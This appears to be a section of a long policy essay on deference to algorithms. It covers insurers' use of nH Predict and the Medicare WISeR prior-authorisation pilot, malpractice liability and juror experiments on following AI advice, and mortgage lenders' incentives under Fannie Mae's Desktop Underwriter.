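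These figures show that denials rose, but they are weak evidence that nH Predict caused the rise. UnitedHealthcare began handing this work to naviHealth in July 2019, so its reviewers, management and software changed at the same time. The Senate's figures also cover requests for admission, while the lawsuit is mainly about patients whose coverage ended during a stay. UnitedHealth says medical directors never relied on the tool to deny an admission, but its filing implies that coordinators used the tool in some part of admission reviews until May 2023.

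A more recent figure weakens the link further. In a July 2026 letter to the company, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited a federal inspector general's finding that UnitedHealthcare had denied 66% of requests for admission to inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which provide intensive therapy under a specialist doctor. UnitedHealth says that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for these facilities. An insurer can evidently refuse most requests for a service without this algorithm.

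### The lawsuits over nH Predict

The case against UnitedHealth, *Lokken*, is named after a 91-year-old man whose coverage ended while he was recovering from a broken leg and ankle. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because the Medicare Act overrides them. UnitedHealthcare promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care, and in the remaining contract dispute the families say it broke this promise.

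The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), which a magistrate judge issued on 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to produce records of how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and how much money UnitedHealth expected to save on post-acute care when it bought naviHealth. The company must also produce records about the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors, going back to 2017. It does not have to produce the tool's source code, data and rules, or files on inpatient rehabilitation. The judge did not decide whether UnitedHealth used the tool to make coverage decisions, leaving that question for a later stage of the case.

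The personnel records could matter more than the source code because they may show whether coordinators really had to meet the reported targets and what happened to those who didn't. That would be direct evidence of a deviation penalty. UnitedHealth got an extension until 29 April because it had to collect nearly nine years of records, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

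Humana faces a similar lawsuit over its use of nH Predict. In August 2025 a judge dismissed some claims but let others go ahead, including breach of contract and fraud, as Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

### Medicare pays vendors to say no

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation. In 2024 it handled about two requests for every 100 members, compared with about 170 in Medicare Advantage. On 1 January 2026 CMS began testing wider use of prior authorisation in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The six-year pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers 13 kinds of treatment that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections in the spine, nerve-stimulating implants and skin substitutes for wounds.

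CMS hired six technology companies to review the requests with the help of AI. A licensed clinician has to make the final decision on a denial. Doctors can skip the request and treat the patient anyway, but then the same company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

The vendors earn a share of the spending that their reviews prevent, and CMS adjusts that share for measures such as speed and the experience of doctors and patients. If the share were 10%, stopping a $1,000 injection would earn the vendor $100, while approving it would earn nothing. A flat fee for each review would remove the temptation to deny care, along with the vendor's reason to look hard for waste. The quality adjustment should help if it costs the vendor more than a wrongful denial brings in.

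Officials estimated that Cohere Health, the vendor in Texas, approved only 62% of requests on the first try, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, in which the critical newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered relays a Washington Post investigation. About 77% of requests succeeded in 2024 under traditional Medicare's older prior authorisation rules. The comparison is rough because those rules cover different services and a first refusal often means only that a document is missing. Cohere Health said that its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". That can be true even when the first-try approval rate is low, as in the example of the strict setting.

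The launch went badly. A manager at an Ohio urology practice estimated that answers took two weeks, against a target of 72 hours. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who drives two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection. In February he arrived to find that he needed approval first, and he had to make the trip again. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for CMS's internal records, which include complaints of harm to patients, according to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that within three months of the launch, CMS had asked at least four of the six vendors for explanations or plans to correct problems.

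The government argues that Medicare wastes billions of dollars on treatments with little or no benefit, and that some of them put patients at risk. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they earn more by doing more. Checking a request in advance may also be easier on an honest doctor than auditing her bills afterwards. CMS also has a precedent in an earlier programme, which required prior authorisation for routine, non-emergency ambulance trips and saved about $650 million over four years, according to KFF. CMS then expanded it nationwide.

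WISeR has reduced treatment. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett found that over the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5% in the six pilot states, relative to the trend in the rest of the country, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said that they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Either accurate screening or a broken website would produce a fall like this. CMS still plans to add more services, and in the summer Senate Republicans voted down an attempt by Democrats to end the pilot.

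### The "90% error rate"

The *Lokken* complaint alleges that UnitedHealth knew its model "has a 90% error rate" (quoted in Mealey's, *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI*, 2026). Dinerstein explains that this figure is the share of appealed denials that the company or a judge later reversed. News stories often repeat it as if it came from a test of the algorithm.

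This figure covers only denials that were appealed, so it isn't the error rate of all denials. Nor is it the error rate of nH Predict, which forecasts a length of stay and doesn't issue denials. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of members appeal. Out of 1,000 denials, that would be two appeals and fewer than two reversals, and the figure doesn't show whether the other 998 denials were right.

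The same problem affects the national figures. KFF's latest analysis, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), covers 2025. The largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests, and they reversed 67% of the denials that somebody appealed. Insurers didn't have to publish the number of appeals. In 2024, patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of denials, so suppose that the share stayed the same. If a reversal means that the denial was wrong, then:

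share of denials that were wrong = 0.115 × 0.67 + 0.885 × u

Here u is the share of wrong denials among those that nobody appealed, which the appeal figures can't reveal.

| Wrong denials among those nobody appealed (u) | Wrong denials overall |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 30% | 34% |
| 67% | 67% |
| 100% | 96% |

The appeal figures are compatible with almost any value of u between 8% and 96%. The true value is probably below 67%, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. But some people with strong cases never appeal because they are too ill or can't make sense of the letter.

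A reversal doesn't always mean that the denial was wrong. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked a document that arrived with the appeal. Insurers may also give in more easily when an outside reviewer will see the case next. In the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, where outside review isn't automatic, insurers reversed only 43% of appealed denials. Even within Medicare Advantage, Centene reversed more than 90% and Kaiser Permanente 40%, and it is hard to believe that Centene's first decisions were that much worse.

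A random sample of denials avoids most of these problems. In 2022 the health department's inspector general published a study in which doctors re-examined such a sample from 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers, whether or not anyone had appealed. They found that 13% of the denied prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The denials dated from 2019, when patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. Together, these figures suggest that between 8% and 14% of the unappealed denials were wrong, depending on how many of the successful appeals relied on new documents.

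That is far below 90%, but if 13% of the 4.1 million denials in 2024 were wrong, about 530,000 requests should have been approved. The sample came from a single week in June 2019, a month before naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare, so it provides no evidence about nH Predict. Repeating the exercise with recent denials would be more useful than collecting appeal statistics.

### What insurers and their critics want from AI

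The share of health insurers that use AI depends on which uses are counted. In a 2024 NAIC survey of 93 large health insurers in 16 states, 84% said they used AI for some operational purpose. Smaller shares used it for utilisation management in a broad sense (56%), deciding claims (44%) and prior authorisation (37%), according to Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*.

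Insurers have a decent case for automation. Their median response time for a standard request in 2025 was about one day, while Medicare Advantage rules allowed 14, and KFF thinks technology is probably part of the reason. More than 90% of requests succeed, so approving the easy ones automatically saves many people a wait. Sutter, the critic of insurers' routing, told TechTarget that her own company's automated system for scans answers within an hour and succeeds 92% of the time. Software also applies the same criteria to everyone, which human reviewers are unlikely to do, judging by Kahneman's findings on underwriters. Insurers say a clinician still signs every medical denial.

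Executives at nearly every large health insurer have also told Wall Street analysts that they expect AI to save money, according to Norman and Tahir in *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*. Some of the savings would come from paying fewer reviewers, which needn't hurt patients. Some could come from paying for less care, and investors have no particular reason to prefer one source of savings over the other.

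Mello and colleagues, a Stanford group that also vets AI tools for the university's hospitals, see benefits for insurers as well as for medical practices and patients. AI can approve easy requests and help a practice find the right evidence in a patient's record, so that fewer requests fail for lack of a document. It can also draft appeals. If appealing took two minutes, far more than 11.5% of patients might do it, and insurers would have less to gain from doubtful denials.

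The Stanford group worries most that the doctor who signs the denial may not be reviewing much. AI tools often gather the evidence and write the summary she reads. If the summary leaves out a patient's failed physiotherapy, she will probably agree that the patient doesn't qualify for a scan and believe she reached this view herself. A tool that learns from an insurer's past decisions will also learn its mistakes. For example, a tool that predicts which appeals will succeed may steer patients away from the kinds of appeals that the insurer has wrongly rejected before. The group concedes that there is little hard evidence about how well any of these tools work, and Mello says insurers haven't released the data that would support their claims.

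Mello and colleagues propose that insurers use AI only to approve straightforward requests. For more complex requests, they accept a slower review in which a clinician reads the file without an AI-written summary or recommendation to deny.

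## Malpractice law and liability insurers: when following the system is the safer choice

A doctor who overrides software also has to consider her liability insurer, which pays if her patient sues. The patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, that she breached it and that the breach caused an injury. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain that the United States and Germany share this framework but differ in who judges whether the doctor was careful enough. American juries decide which side's hired experts to believe, while German courts appoint an independent expert whose opinion often settles the case.

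Courts traditionally judged malpractice by custom, meaning what other doctors normally do. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, note that some American jurisdictions now ask what a reasonable physician would do, which leaves more room for a doctor with a good reason to depart from custom. Most malpractice cases settle before trial, but the terms depend on what the two sides think a jury would decide.

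### Four cases, two of which reach a lawyer

A doctor's legal risk comes from following a recommendation that proves wrong or rejecting one that proves right. When the doctor's choice proves correct, the patient usually does well and nobody sues.

How a court treats those two cases depends on what the software recommended. In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen imagined a patient with ovarian cancer whose doctor consults an AI system about her chemotherapy. The system recommends either the usual dose or a much larger one. The table shows who would probably be liable for harm under two standards of care. The third column follows the scholars' reading of current law.

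| Software recommended | Doctor | If custom is the standard | If following the software is the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose, wrongly | follows | Not liable | Not liable |
| Usual dose, rightly | gives the unusual dose | Liable | Liable |
| Unusual dose, wrongly | follows | Liable | Not liable |
| Unusual dose, rightly | gives the usual dose | Not liable | Liable |

The safest choice is always the usual dose under the first standard and whatever the software recommends under the second. These choices differ only when the software recommends an unusual dose, which is also when its recommendation might be based on something the doctor doesn't know.

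A court could also take a middle position and require doctors to consult a system but not obey it. Similarly, a doctor may have to order a blood test but doesn't have to treat every abnormal result. Under that standard, a doctor could safely override the software if she had a good reason and could prove it.

Courts have sometimes raised the standard of care before a profession did. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tug owners didn't supply radios. In 1974, Washington State's supreme court held eye doctors liable for not giving a woman in her early thirties a simple glaucoma test, although the profession didn't routinely test people under 40. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging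 argument that doctors could similarly be negligent if they don't use an accurate AI tool that would have prevented an error. The duty might also extend to software the doctor didn't choose. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, suggest that doctors may have to ask patients whether a chatbot has advised them about their medicines.

### Jurors prefer doctors who agree with the machine

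Tobia and colleagues tested the chemotherapy example in an experiment in March 2020. They recruited about 2,000 US adults and analysed answers from the 1,356 who remained after they excluded people who failed comprehension checks. Each person read one version of the story, in which the doctor accepted or rejected advice to give the usual or the unusual dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

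Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors, who played the part of a court's medical expert. The average ratings were:

| Dose given | Did the software recommend it? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Usual | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
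| Unusual | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, agreeing with the software raised the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the usual dose raised it by only 0.68. The jurors therefore gave more weight to agreement with the software than to agreement with the rest of the profession, which is an example of the deviation penalty in a legal setting.

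In 2023, agreement with the software added only 0.42 points to US jurors' ratings, and giving the usual dose added 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues call this a successful replication. The pattern did hold, but the effect of agreeing with the software had shrunk by about two-thirds. It isn't clear that public opinion had changed, because the samples came from different survey companies and nearly half of the Americans recruited in 2023 dropped out or failed the checks.

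In the 2020 study, jurors rated a doctor who accepted unusual AI advice slightly above one who rejected it, and in the 2023 study no group rated either doctor clearly higher. Both results contradict the idea that malpractice law deters doctors from following such advice. When the software recommended the usual dose, every group rated acceptance higher. A doctor who gave a different dose in that case would be going against both standard practice and the software's recommendation.

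The German doctors rated everyone more generously than American jurors did, and considered it just as reasonable to accept unusual advice as usual advice. This suggests that leaving the judgement to experts wouldn't remove the pressure to follow a system. But the doctors came from four academic hospitals, and presumably few of them had much experience as court experts.

Participants in these studies gave ratings rather than verdicts, and they didn't hear rival experts or argue with other jurors. Nearly all the average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale. Every scenario involved cancer treatment and a system that the hospital used routinely. Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked whether most doctors would have made the same choice. They predict that jurors will favour AI advice more strongly as its use becomes more common.

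### Missing what the software found

The problem is worse for radiologists because the image still exists when a case comes to court, and sometimes the AI's marks do too. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions permanently store AI findings with the images. It also cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than half named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 people to judge radiologists who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Some participants read about a radiologist working alone, while others learned that an AI system had also missed the problem or had found it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that, for the brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when the AI had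 also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

So an AI that agrees with the radiologist slightly lowers her chance of losing a lawsuit, and one that disagrees raises it by about three times as much. On these figures, if the AI flags more than about a quarter of the bleeds that she still misses, she is more likely to lose the average case than if she had worked without it. But she should also miss fewer bleeds with the AI. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* points out that AI could reduce lawsuits overall by catching errors before the radiologist signs her report.

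Information about the AI's mistakes helped the defence. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan reduced support for the patient from half to a third. Bernstein thinks people otherwise assume AI "gets everything perfect". So a hospital that never measures its software's error rate makes its own doctors harder to defend.

In 2026 the same team tested whether reading a scan before seeing the AI's result affects how people judge a radiologist's liability. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version she read the scan only after seeing the flag, and in the other she read it both before and after. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty when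 she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice.

That 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist with no AI in the earlier study. The two figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that a first reading without the AI might remove most of the extra blame. Jurors seem to punish an override less if they can see that the doctor formed her own opinion. But reading each scan twice uses up some of the time that the hospital may have bought the software to save. It is also unknown whether reading twice protects a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

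Doctors win about 80% of the verdicts in real US malpractice trials, so the percentages in these experiments are poor forecasts of how often a radiologist would lose, but the differences between versions of the story are more informative. No version put a radiologist on trial for following a false alarm. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that disagreeing with AI is too risky and that patients suffer anxiety and extra tests as a result. Those patients rarely have an injury worth suing over, so the radiologist's safest response to a doubtful flag is usually another scan.

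### Nobody can sue the software

An AI system can't pay damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 199 mock jurors divided the fault in two scenarios among the victim, the organisation that deployed an AI system, its user and the system itself. A third of them gave the AI some of the blame. When the researchers explained that the AI wasn't a legal person and could bear no fault, the jurors moved much of its share to the user and the victim, although they could also blame the organisation.

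Evidence from real disputes is scarce. *Research on intellectual property rights and legal liability definition* examined 17 disputes over AI systems that diagnose children. It attributes seven to defects in the algorithm and seven to misuse by hospitals or doctors. It concludes that the wrong party was held liable in 11, with hospitals sometimes blamed for developers' defects and developers sometimes blamed for hospitals' misuse. The paper's percentages deserve little weight because the sample is small and the paper describes only 12 of the disputes as misdiagnoses, yet gives causes of misdiagnosis for all 17.

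### Could the law make doctors rely on machines too much?

In 2019 Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau, two law professors and a computer scientist, argued in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that malpractice law might eventually damage the quality of diagnosis. Once software is demonstrably better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis, they argued, courts would treat its use as the standard of care. At first, doctors and software would work well together because they make different mistakes. As the software improved, a doctor who overruled it would be right less often, and she would face a lawsuit whenever she was wrong. Hospitals would also see little reason to keep paying for her opinion.

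Over time, doctors who stop diagnosing lose the skill and can no longer check the machine. New medical records would mostly contain the machine's diagnoses, so developers would train each new version on the previous version's output. If diseases or patients changed, fewer people could notice that the software had gone wrong. Froomkin and his co-authors therefore want the law to require meaningful participation by a doctor, even where the machine alone would do better in the short run.

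Price, Gerke and Cohen argue that current law discourages doctors from following unusual AI advice because it judges them against customary practice. Their account conflicts less than it seems to with that of Froomkin's group, which describes a future in which the custom has changed. The juror experiments fully support neither account. Jurors already reward doctors for agreeing with software, but they leave doctors free to accept or reject an unusual recommendation.

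Another reply is that it is reasonable for doctors to rely on software that diagnoses better than they do. If they override it as badly as most of the judges in the bail study did, fear of a lawsuit would improve their diagnoses by making them defer to it. That fear does harm only if doctors would otherwise correct more of the software's mistakes than they add of their own.

Malpractice law may also be too weak to have such large effects. A study of New York hospitals in the 1980s found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. But doctors fear lawsuits more than those odds justify, and the worry about future training data doesn't depend on lawsuits, since any pressure strong enough to make doctors stop disagreeing would raise it. The argument's remedy seems to be its weakest part, because a law can require a doctor to take part in a diagnosis much more easily than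 it can make her contribution meaningful.

### Splitting the bill between the doctor and the developer

If doctors defer because they fear paying damages, shifting some of that liability to the software's developer is not a simple remedy, according to the mathematical model in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025).

Imagine a treatment that helps some patients with a disease and harms anyone who doesn't have it. The software predicts whether the patient has the disease, and it is right with probability q. If the prediction is negative, the doctor doesn't treat. If it is positive, she treats unless her own checking shows that this patient wouldn't benefit anyway. A fraction v of patients with the disease would benefit, and e is the chance that her checking gives her the answer. When the prediction is positive, the expected harm is:

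(1 − q) × [1 − (1 − v)e] × c

Here c is the cost of treating someone who doesn't have the disease, of which the doctor pays a share α and the developer pays the rest. She checks until further checking is no longer worth the effort. If she overestimates the software's accuracy, she underestimates what checking would save her and checks too little.

For illustration, let the harm cost $100,000 and let half of the patients with the disease benefit. The software is right 90% of the time, and checking that succeeds with probability e costs the doctor $5,000 × e² in time and effort. The chance that her checking succeeds is then:

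| Doctor's share of the damages | She knows the software is 90% accurate | She thinks it is 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 25% |
| Half | 25% | 12.5% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

A doctor with realistic beliefs reaches the best level for society, 50%, only if she pays for all the harm. Full liability also gives the developer the right incentive, because she will pay more for software that makes her less likely to be sued. Obidzinski and Oytana therefore find that making the user fully liable is best when she judges the software's accuracy correctly.

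This result does not hold if the doctor is overconfident in the software. If she always believes the error rate is half its true value, an improvement in accuracy from 90% to 94% looks to her like one from 95% to 97%. She will pay for only half of the gain, so the developer invests too little. If her confidence rises faster than the true accuracy, the developer invests too much, because it can charge for more improvement than it delivers.

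Making the developer pay part of the damages can help, but it also leaves the doctor with less at stake, so she checks less. More accurate software makes her check less too, so a developer who shares the cost of her carelessness has a reason to limit accuracy. Sharing damages works best where overconfidence had led the developer to spend too much on accuracy. The developer then spends less, the doctor trusts the software a little less, and she may check more even though she pays a smaller share.

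An alternative is to make the developer liable only if the software falls below a minimum accuracy. Using an earlier version of the model in *Advisory algorithms and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2022) concluded that this would generally produce the best result. They were more doubtful in 2025. A court would have to know the right minimum and find out how much the developer had invested, and a minimum would not stop the developer from spending too much. The EU extended its product liability rules to software in October 2024, but withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025.

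In the model, the doctor can refuse a treatment that the software supports, but she can't act against the software's warning. The model therefore can't show how liability affects a radiologist who dismisses a flag, which is the situation in Bernstein's experiments. It also assumes that the doctor pays her own share of the damages, whereas in practice her liability insurer normally pays.

### Anaesthetists and their insurer

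Liability insurers have changed medical practice before. In the early 1980s CRICO, the insurer that covers Harvard's hospitals, found that anaesthetists were about 3% of the doctors it insured but accounted for about 12% of its payouts. A committee of anaesthetists from nine hospitals reviewed the accidents and found that many began when nobody noticed that a patient had stopped getting enough oxygen.

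In 1985 the Harvard hospitals adopted compulsory monitoring standards, which John Eichhorn and colleagues published the following year. An anaesthetist or nurse anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout the operation, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously. Any ventilator in use had to have an alarm that sounded if the breathing circuit disconnected. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar national standards in 1986 and later added the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood. Some insurers offered lower premiums to anaesthetists who used the new monitors.

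Insurers also gave researchers access to their closed claims. In 1989 John Tinker and colleagues reported that reviewers of 1,097 claims thought better monitoring could have prevented about 32% of the injuries. The reviewers knew how each case had ended, which makes an accident look more preventable than it was.

At the Harvard hospitals, Eichhorn counted ten serious anaesthetic accidents among 757,000 fairly healthy patients before the standards and one among 244,000 afterwards. With so few accidents, chance alone would produce a drop at least this large about one time in five. A Danish-led trial published in 1993 randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have a pulse oximeter or not. Staff with the device noticed far more episodes of low oxygen, but the trial found no clear reduction in complications or deaths. Anaesthesia did become much safer over these decades, probably in part because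 of the monitors, along with better drugs and training.

The insurer succeeded because it covered all the doctors involved, had the claims data to prove the problem and could ask for the same few measures everywhere. The standards also specified what anaesthetists should monitor but left the treatment to them. A rule that doctors must follow an AI's diagnosis would go much further, and no insurer has comparable claims data to justify one.

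### What malpractice insurers do about AI

Insurers have a motive to encourage diagnostic software. The national database of Candello, CRICO's claims-data business, includes more than 12,000 diagnosis-related malpractice cases closed between 2015 and 2024. These cases cost about $4 billion, or roughly $330,000 each.

There is little public evidence that insurers act on this motive. Malpractice insurers commonly give small discounts for risk management courses, but the insurers and trade publications cited here describe no discount for using diagnostic AI and no surcharge for overriding it. Such terms could exist in private contracts with hospitals. *AI in Medical Professional Liability*, an article by Waszak and Lipham in a trade magazine for malpractice insurers, is mainly about how insurers can use AI in their own work, though it mentions clinical AI as a new source of claims.

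| What insurers could use | What they are known to do about AI |
|---|---|
| Policy wording | The Doctors Company, a large US malpractice insurer, had no AI exclusion in October 2025 |
| Riders (additions to a policy) | Some insurers offer them to practices that rely heavily on AI |
| Conditions of cover | Trade press reports of compulsory training |
| Advice | Record how AI influenced a decision, and why |
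| Premium credits for following AI | No public example in these sources |

Deepika Srivastava, the chief operating officer of The Doctors Company, said in Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025) that the company would still defend a doctor if AI played a role in a claim, and might pay the damages. She also said that the riders some other insurers offer may distinguish between tools authorised by the Food and Drug Administration and experimental ones. Such a distinction would reward doctors for choosing an authorised tool, whether or not they follow its advice.

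Risk & Insurance's *Malpractice in the Digital Age* (2025) reports that many insurers are starting to exclude AI from coverage or to require special training. It also reports a 14% rise in claims involving AI tools between 2022 and 2024, but it takes the figure from unnamed insurers' internal data and doesn't give the number of claims. The use of AI probably grew by more than 14% over that period, in which case claims per use fell.

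The clearest influence on a doctor's daily work is advice about record-keeping. Candello tells doctors to note when and how they used an AI recommendation and the reasons for their decision. The advice applies equally whether they follow the recommendation or override it, so it should encourage them to explain their decisions more than to obey the software, but in practice a doctor who agrees with the software has less to explain.

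*AI in Healthcare* (2025), from ProAssurance, another malpractice insurer, warns about the recordings made by "AI scribes", which listen to consultations and draft the notes. A recording that differs even slightly from the final note could help a patient's lawyer discredit the whole record. ProAssurance sees little justification for keeping the audio once the doctor has an accurate note, and recommends a consistent deletion policy. Deleting the audio protects patients' privacy and the doctor's defence, but it also destroys the best evidence of the software's errors.

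### Policies that exclude AI

Since January 2026, American insurers have had a standard exclusion for some AI claims under commercial general liability policies, the basic cover that businesses buy for injuries to the public. The Insurance Services Office, which writes model policy forms for the industry, introduced it. The law firm Fenwick's guide, *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, explains that the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. In policies that protect company directors or cover employment disputes, some insurers have gone further and exclude claims arising from any use of AI.

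These exclusions have little direct effect on a doctor accused of a wrong diagnosis, because her malpractice policy is separate and general liability policies usually exclude professional services. They also don't apply to a conventional sepsis score, which isn't generative AI. A hospital that lets a chatbot talk to patients may be more exposed, since an injured patient could sue over the hospital's conduct as a business. Fenwick warns that the same event can fall under different policies depending on how the lawyer words the claim, and that each policy may have its own gap in coverage.

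An AI exclusion gives whoever buys the policy a reason to avoid the technology, the opposite of what happened with the anaesthetists' monitors. It gives a professional who already has the recommendation on her screen much less reason to reject it. If her policy excluded every claim arising from the use of AI, the insurer could refuse to pay when she followed bad advice and might also refuse when she rejected good advice. She would then have to rely on the jury, and the experiments suggest that jurors would be kinder if she had followed the advice.

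## Automated underwriting: how loan buyers and reinsurers reward following the system

American mortgage lenders work under terms, publicly available online, that reward them for following software. Malpractice insurers publish no such terms for doctors.

### Why lenders care what Fannie Mae will buy

A lender that keeps a $300,000 mortgage may have that money tied up for 30 years. If it sells the loan, it can lend the money again. The main buyers are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to buy mortgages and turn them into securities for investors. *The Single-Family Mortgage Industry in the Internet Era* (Pafenberg, 2004), a research paper from the companies' regulator, reports that lenders had financed most mortgages that lack federal insurance this way since the mid-1980s. Lenders that aren't banks need the sale most. They have no deposits to lend, so they take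 short-term loans against each new mortgage and repay them when it sells, as Rahman (2024) explains in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*.

The buyer relies on the lender's promises, called representations and warranties, that each loan meets the buyer's rules. If a promise is false, Fannie Mae can make the lender buy the loan back or cover the loss, under its *Enforcement Relief for Breaches of Certain Representations and Warranties Related to Underwriting* (2025). By then the borrower has often stopped paying. Suppose the lender has to buy back a $300,000 loan that is now worth $220,000. If it earns $3,000 on a typical loan, it needs the profit from about 27 others to cover the $80,000 loss.

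### One application through Desktop Underwriter

Fannie Mae's automated underwriting system is called Desktop Underwriter. Freddie Mac's was called Loan Prospector and is now Loan Product Advisor.

Suppose a self-employed plumber earns $8,000 a month and would spend $3,800 of that, or 47.5%, on her new mortgage and other debts. A loan officer enters her income, debts and savings, along with details of the property and the loan terms she wants, and the system combines these with her credit report. Under the older manual rules, one serious weakness was often enough to get an application rejected. Automated systems let strengths offset weaknesses, according to *Automated Underwriting*, a 2006 post on the blog Credit Slips.

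Desktop Underwriter then returns one of four answers. "Approve/Eligible" means the risk is acceptable and the loan fits Fannie Mae's purchase rules. "Approve/Ineligible" means the risk is acceptable but the loan breaks a purchase rule. "Refer with Caution" means the system doesn't approve the risk, and "Out of Scope" means it can't assess this kind of loan.

An approval comes with a list of conditions, such as proof of the plumber's income. The lender's underwriter collects the documents and checks that each condition is met. If the documented income differs from the figure submitted by more than a set tolerance, she has to correct the data and resubmit the application. Only the final submission counts, so the lender can also change the terms, for example by asking for a larger down payment, and see whether the result improves. After closing, the lender sells the loan to Fannie Mae along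 with its Desktop Underwriter case number.

The underwriter still has plenty to do, but most of it is checking data, such as verifying that a plumber earns $8,000. The system decides whether that income is enough.

### What the lender no longer has to promise

Under Fannie Mae's *Limited Waiver and Enforcement Relief of Representations and Warranties*, a chapter of its Selling Guide dated 5 November 2025, a lender whose loan receives an "Approve/Eligible" result from automated underwriting no longer has to promise that the borrower was creditworthy or that the loan was eligible for sale to Fannie Mae, with a few exceptions. To qualify, the data must be complete, accurate and truthful, the file must contain the required proof, and the lender must have met every listed condition.

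| | Approved by Desktop Underwriter | Manually underwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the data | Lender answers for it | Lender answers for it |
| Judgement that the borrower is creditworthy | Lender is excused from the day of sale | Lender answers for it at first |
| Value and condition of the property | Lender answers for it, unless it has separate relief | Same |
| Later relief from buying the loan back | After 36 monthly payments with a good record, or after Fannie Mae reviews the full file and accepts it | Same |
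| Fraud, false data or a defective title | Lender answers for the life of the loan | Same |

A good record means no more than two payments 30 days late, none 60 days late, and a loan less than 30 days behind at the 36th payment. The two columns therefore differ mainly in the first three years, when a default is most likely to make someone reopen the file.

Suppose Fannie Mae disagrees with the lender's judgement of the borrower on 1% of manually underwritten loans and makes the lender buy them back, at a loss of $80,000 each. That costs the lender an average of $800 per manually underwritten loan, more than a quarter of the $3,000 profit. The real figure may be much smaller, but a lender can budget for this deviation penalty. The waiver doesn't cover a loan that the system marks "Out of Scope", "even if the underwriter believes that the mortgage should be approved".

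Some terms penalise even cautious departures from the software. Fannie Mae approves certain outside tools for calculating self-employment income, and it excuses the lender from calculation errors if the lender doesn't override the result and enters exactly the same figure in Desktop Underwriter. Suppose the tool gives the plumber's income as $8,000, but her underwriter would rather use $7,500 because a large contract has just ended. If the underwriter enters $7,500, the lender loses that relief. The rule for Fannie Mae's own Income Calculator is better because it lets the lender use a lower figure than the tool's but not a higher one.

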